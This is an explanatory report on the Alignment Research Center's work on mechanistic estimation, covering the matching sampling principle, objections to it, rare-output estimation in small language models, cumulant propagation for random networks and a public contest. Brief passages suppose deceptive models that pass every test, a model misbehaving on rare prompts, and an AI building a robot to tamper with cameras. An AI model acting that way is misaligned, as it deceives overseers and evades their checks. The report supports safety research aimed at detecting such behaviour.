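In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post *Competing with sampling*, Neyman set the standard that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling that takes about the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

Take a network *M* that turns strings of *n* bits into numbers. The estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three conditions:

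1. It runs in time O(Time(*M*)/ε²), or at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run *M* on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of *M*'s output.
3. It is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves on average. If ε is 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 inputs. If *M* outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so the estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point.

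This version is too easy to satisfy because the explanation can contain the answer. If *M*'s average output is 0.3172, the explanation can be "0.3172", and the estimator can copy it.

Neyman's solution is to split the input into a context, *c*, and a remainder, *x*. The explanation is written before *c* is chosen at random, and the estimator then has to find the average over *x* for that context. With a 100-bit context there are about 10³⁰ different answers, far too many for the explanation to list. The squared error, averaged over contexts, must be at most ε² times the average variance. Neyman doesn't ask for accuracy in every context, because *c* might be the code of an arbitrary program, which an explanation written beforehand couldn't describe.

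Suppose a circuit looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Neyman argues that a mechanistic estimate should be able to keep up with sampling, because a gap too large to be chance must come from some structure. Perhaps several gates share an input, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then specify those bits, and the estimator can try all the combinations.

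If there is only time for 512 of them, it should assume the rest are split evenly. Its typical error would then be about half that of 512 random samples. That improvement is not dramatic, which is why the general principle is only that it can match sampling. ARC expects much bigger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

An explanation isn't much use if nobody can find it. In a "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the first trains the network. The second algorithm has access to the same random choices and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which Neyman considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe. Following the training also helps when the weights are odd for no deeper reason. For example, if the training algorithm tried thousands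 of random networks and kept the strangest, the second algorithm can use that fact as the explanation.

### Two examples and a missing definition

Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. You would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure the combined chance of 10⁻¹⁸ directly, but only about three million to estimate the three chances separately. (This is still partly sampling. A fully mechanistic estimate would also work out the three chances from the weights.)

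Suppose that a rough analysis puts a network's average output at zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. The sampling estimate is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known cases and leaves all the others at zero. For 100-bit inputs, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low, yet it must not be corrected until someone supplies an explanation. This rule is meant to guard against deceptive models, which also pass every test, so a method that treats the tests as typical would rate them as trustworthy.

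The third condition matters most because sampling already meets the other two on average. But "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole. Researchers can only check whether particular estimators that ARC accepts as mechanistic perform at least as well as sampling.

Winer tries to define the word in a 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. His main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, each part of it, and anything calculated from it. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, that is no reason to believe they do so in general. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the rest. Winer admits that the overview won't give readers a complete sense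 of the concept.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that a network has picked up from its data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". That pairing comes from American history, so an explanation of the network has to assume it. But if the explanation can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it will never expose a model that is pretending. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could allow the first assumption and rule out the second. One ARC researcher replied that the team could start with a more limited goal, but later conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem.

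A reply from 2026, almost certainly by Christiano, gives a bolder answer. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to take as given only simple facts about the data. For example, it should be possible to calculate from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen hurts its chances against a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. "The model always behaves well" wouldn't count as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano thinks this makes the plan more ambitious but easier to prove wrong. ARC has not yet tested the part about real data.

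Another weak point is the assumption that a prompt's qualities are independent. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each quality appears in two prompts out of 10,000, multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and the model's weights may not show how often. ARC answered that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows", but Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant after more than a year at ARC.

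In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi concluded that either ARC's research was fundamentally unsound or he had failed to grasp the basics. Neyman replied that Matolcsi might only be missing "some of the finer details", since his objections were already several layers deep in the argument. Neyman took no position on whether the objections were fatal. Matolcsi disagreed that he was missing only details, because friends who knew nothing about ARC had stumped him within minutes by asking what it means to know as much as the model does, how an explanation could still cover an AI that builds a robot to tamper with the cameras, and what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour.

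The matching sampling principle partly answers the last of these, since an explanation is good enough if it lets the estimator do as well as sampling. It doesn't answer the other two. Matolcsi also admitted he couldn't tell whether the answers he had heard from Christiano and Xu were sound or self-deception.

### What is still vague, and the odds

Winer, speaking only for himself in his overview, says that estimators for particular kinds of network are the most developed part of the plan, while turning a network's structure into usable advice is much less developed. His best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero has a huge number of weights, but the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to recreate it. He calls many of these thoughts "half-baked", because the team doesn't fully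 understand a single non-trivial example.

ARC has also spent very little time on real-world data, though Winer thinks this problem has recently been split into manageable technical questions. He thinks the most neglected part is choosing what to align an AI to. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the plan to catch a model that gets good results for the wrong reasons. Winer can't begin to say how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

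When Christiano returned in August 2026, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one is feasible. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. Matolcsi puts the chance of success at roughly zero.

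### Neyman outside ARC

Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), overlaps with his work at ARC. In its ninth chapter, on estimating quantities by deduction, he looks for estimators of logical circuits whose estimates add up properly and respect proofs.

Neyman has also written about what should happen if alignment succeeds. His memo *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* assumes that someone has built an aligned superintelligence. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Neyman wrote the memo in January 2024 for a meeting on existential security and published it later at the suggestion of the philosopher Will MacAskill.

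In a personal capacity, Neyman has urged readers to donate to two Democratic candidates for the US House of Representatives, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California. As state legislators, Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and Wiener wrote SB 53. Another post, which Neyman published for an anonymous author, describes these as the only US laws designed to protect against catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Larger campaign donations are public in the United States, and could count against someone who works on AI policy and later wants a job in a Republican administration.

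## Can the team's methods beat random sampling?

The team has beaten random sampling on small trained language models with methods that still rely on samples. It has also beaten random sampling on networks with random weights, without using any samples. It has not yet made a mechanistic estimate that beats sampling on a trained network of substantial size.

### Rare outputs in language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton turned the problem in Xu's essay on tail risk into one they could measure. They used three small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the token it assigns the highest probability of coming next. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token on random prompts.

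Gabriel Wu and Hilton generated prompts in eight ways, such as stringing together English words, Spanish tokens or hexadecimal digits. For each model and type of prompt, they ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true frequencies of tokens. They then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The measured frequencies are rough at the bottom of this range, where 4.3 billion prompts produce a token only about four times. Each estimation method could run the model 2¹⁶ times, or 65,536. In that many runs, random sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

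One approach was importance sampling, which samples more of the prompts that are likely to produce the target token and then corrects for the skew. If a prompt is sampled 1,000 times more often than it normally would be, each hit on it counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. The simpler version changes the odds at each position in the prompt separately. A second version moves from prompt to prompt by replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that produce the target, such as when the target appears only if the last two tokens match.

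Quadratic logit decomposition runs ordinary prompts and records the activations just before the model turns them into scores for each token. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, assumes that they are also independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Sorting the records first avoids having to check every pair. The method applies the presumption of independence, but it gets the distributions of the two parts from samples, so its estimate isn't mechanistic.

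Importance sampling generally did best, followed by extrapolating from activations, and both beat random sampling. But the researchers preferred extrapolation for future work, because importance sampling fails if it can't find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also much the same as adversarial training, which developers already do. Extrapolation might help developers reduce the chance of an output that nobody has triggered.

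The ranking depends partly on how the methods are scored. Gabriel Wu and Hilton used a score that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 1.4 points for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) of Johns Hopkins University object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, eight steps that each have a one in ten chance give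 an overall probability of one in 100 million. At each step, the estimator keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates variations on them.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat the strongest older method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could perform best, because it tends to overestimate. That bias is a fault in most uses, but someone checking for catastrophic risks might prefer overestimating a risk to being falsely reassured.

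### One neuron, then two layers

The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models, as Hilton explained in a talk on low probability estimation. The main result so far appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Lecomte, Winer, Robinson, Hilton and Christiano. The paper studies a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates matrix multiplications with a fixed non-linear function. The weights are random, and the aim is to estimate that particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

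Beating random sampling is easy for a single neuron. For the earlier ReLU neuron with weights 3 and 4, a formula immediately gives the average output, about 1.99. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.92, so an average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.29. Cutting that to 0.029 would take 10,000 samples.

A second neuron takes the same inputs but has weights 4 and 3, and its average output is also 1.99. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU again. Its true average is 0.28. If you treat the two outputs as independent and their difference as a bell curve, you get 1.65, nearly six times the true average. The two outputs usually rise and fall together, and accounting for their covariance lowers the estimate to 0.39. The rest of the error arises because the difference between two ReLU outputs doesn't follow a bell curve.

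Cumulants are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and how three neurons vary together. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, which keeps these departures small. A short list of cumulants can therefore describe a layer well.

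Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them at every step through the network. A matrix multiplication changes them according to an exact rule. The activation function is harder to handle, so the algorithm approximates it with a series of polynomials and keeps only the most important terms. At the end, it returns the first-order cumulant of the output, which is the average.

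Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced this method in 2022, but the plain version isn't accurate enough. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is small but the variance of a single neuron isn't, so cutting off the series causes much more error when the same neuron appears twice. Wilson Wu and colleagues handle these cases separately, and when the highest order is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order up. When they removed both corrections, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

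### What the theorem guarantees

One run of a network of width *n* takes about *n*² operations per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get a typical error of ε, so it costs about *n*²/ε². Wilson Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can match that accuracy at a cost of about *n*/ε², which is *n* times less. The proof has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the width grows.
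- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 2/*n*, and the error is an average over such networks.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU isn't one, though the authors believe that the proof would extend to it with more work.
- ε² is at most about 1/*n*², but doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/*n*.

At width 256, the last condition requires roughly the accuracy that sampling gets from 65,000 inputs or more. For looser tolerances, the proof shows only that the method matches sampling. The proof also ignores constant factors, which get worse with depth, so we can't tell from it how wide a network has to be for the method to beat sampling.

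The algorithm needs less computation because of how it stores the cumulants. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has more than four billion. For the third order and above, the authors found a compressed form that every step of the calculation preserves, which reduces the work by a factor of about *n*.

### Measurements at width 256

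The team tested ReLU networks with random weights and compared its algorithm's estimates with averages over 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly did only 1 to 10 times better than plain sampling.

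The depth problem fits a formula that the team conjectures but hasn't proved. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *L* hidden layers, the squared error should be at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. Doubling the depth would raise this limit sixteenfold for *K* = 4. The constant depends on *K*, which may explain why higher orders can make the estimate worse in networks that are too narrow.

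The results on rare events matter more for what ARC wants the method to do. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave cumulant propagation about as many operations as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs. With that many operations, sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation was off by less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that threshold, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

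You can also train a network with these estimates by adjusting its weights to lower the estimated error. The team tried this on distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. The student learned well without any samples, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. The team suspects this is because the student's weights stop being random as soon as it starts to learn.

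The main limit of the result is that its guarantees cover only random networks. In a trained network, a few particular high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would discard them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step in a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The team expects the next step, updating the estimate throughout training, to be much harder.

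The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm is often slower than sampling in actual time. The researchers didn't try to make it run efficiently on real hardware, and some minor calculations take up most of the running time. They think more programming work would fix this.

Before the May paper, the team had tried a case between random and trained networks. The network has one very wide hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the weights after it. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported that an explanation could supply the important statistics, but combining them meant adding up an infinite series. There was time to do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. ARC was still looking for a faster method for layers that were large but not enormous.

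### Random products

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson et al., 2026) applies a similar approach outside neural networks, to estimate the average of a product of many random functions of the same input. The other authors are Neyman, Christiano, Winer, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Gabriel Wu.

In the simplest example, each function outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary through the origin and 0 on the other. The average of the product is the chance that a random point falls on the "1" side of every boundary, or equivalently that every neuron in a layer is active. For the two neurons above, with weights 3 and 4 and weights 4 and 3, that chance is about 45%, while multiplying their separate chances would give 25%.

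With many boundaries, the exact answer becomes too complicated to calculate, so the team multiplies in one function at a time and replaces the result with a simpler function before multiplying in the next. For the boundaries, the simpler function is the polynomial of limited degree that best approximates the result. In 100 dimensions, a budget equal to 10,000 samples allows degree 2. The general method also accounts for how the remaining functions will be chosen, so it can keep whatever is most likely to affect the final answer.

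The same idea works for counting the solutions of random logical formulas and for estimating the permanent of a random matrix. (For a matrix of 0s and 1s, the permanent counts the ways to choose a 1 from every row without using a column twice.) The functions in all these problems are random, so they have no learned structure for an explanation to describe. In 2025 the team had no solution for boundaries that a learning algorithm had chosen, or for random boundaries that favoured some directions in an arbitrary way.

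After matching sampling on these problems, ARC tried to show that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better. The squared error of sampling after *N* samples is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over all *N* is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. It found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas.

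An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, reported on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026). Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, helped with the collaboration, and ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The counterexample disproves a closely related conjecture and makes the main one very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires a mechanistic estimate to do as well as sampling.

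ARC had hoped to use a finite total as a test in place of the undefined word "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for suitable estimators. The test would have been imperfect even without the counterexample, because some sophisticated sampling methods also pass it. The project took about a person-year. ARC now considers it a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

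### Very small trained networks

The team also trained very small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to study learned structure. Hilton (2026) describes them in *AlgZoo* and credits the work to Robinson, Matolcsi and several others. The largest one that the team more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that it seriously tried, but failed, to understand has 432.

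The 432-parameter network's task is to read ten numbers, one at a time, and identify the second largest. A person could write a program for this in a few lines, but according to *AlgZoo*, a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones, would be "a major research breakthrough". The network is recurrent, meaning it reuses the same weights for each number. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing weights makes complicated structure more likely to appear.

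### The public contest

In mid-2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithm for random MLPs, in a contest run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Each entry received a network's weights and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed number of operations. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and as much AI help as they liked. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admitted that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

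In Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of width 256, the most successful methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Under the team's conjectured formula, the important quantity is depth divided by width, which fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. The team had beaten sampling by 10 to 100 times on 4-layer networks with the same 1/64 ratio.

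Phase 1 therefore counts against current methods, at least for deep networks. In a discussion of *ARC progress update matching sampling*, ARC made the broader claim that a mechanistic estimator can beat every kind of sampling. A contest can't refute that claim, because an undiscovered estimator might do better.

At least one Phase 2 entrant combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that takes 75% of its estimate from a form of covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes, in addition to $50,000 for Phase 1, and closed on 17 October. One contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but the final results don't appear to be public yet.
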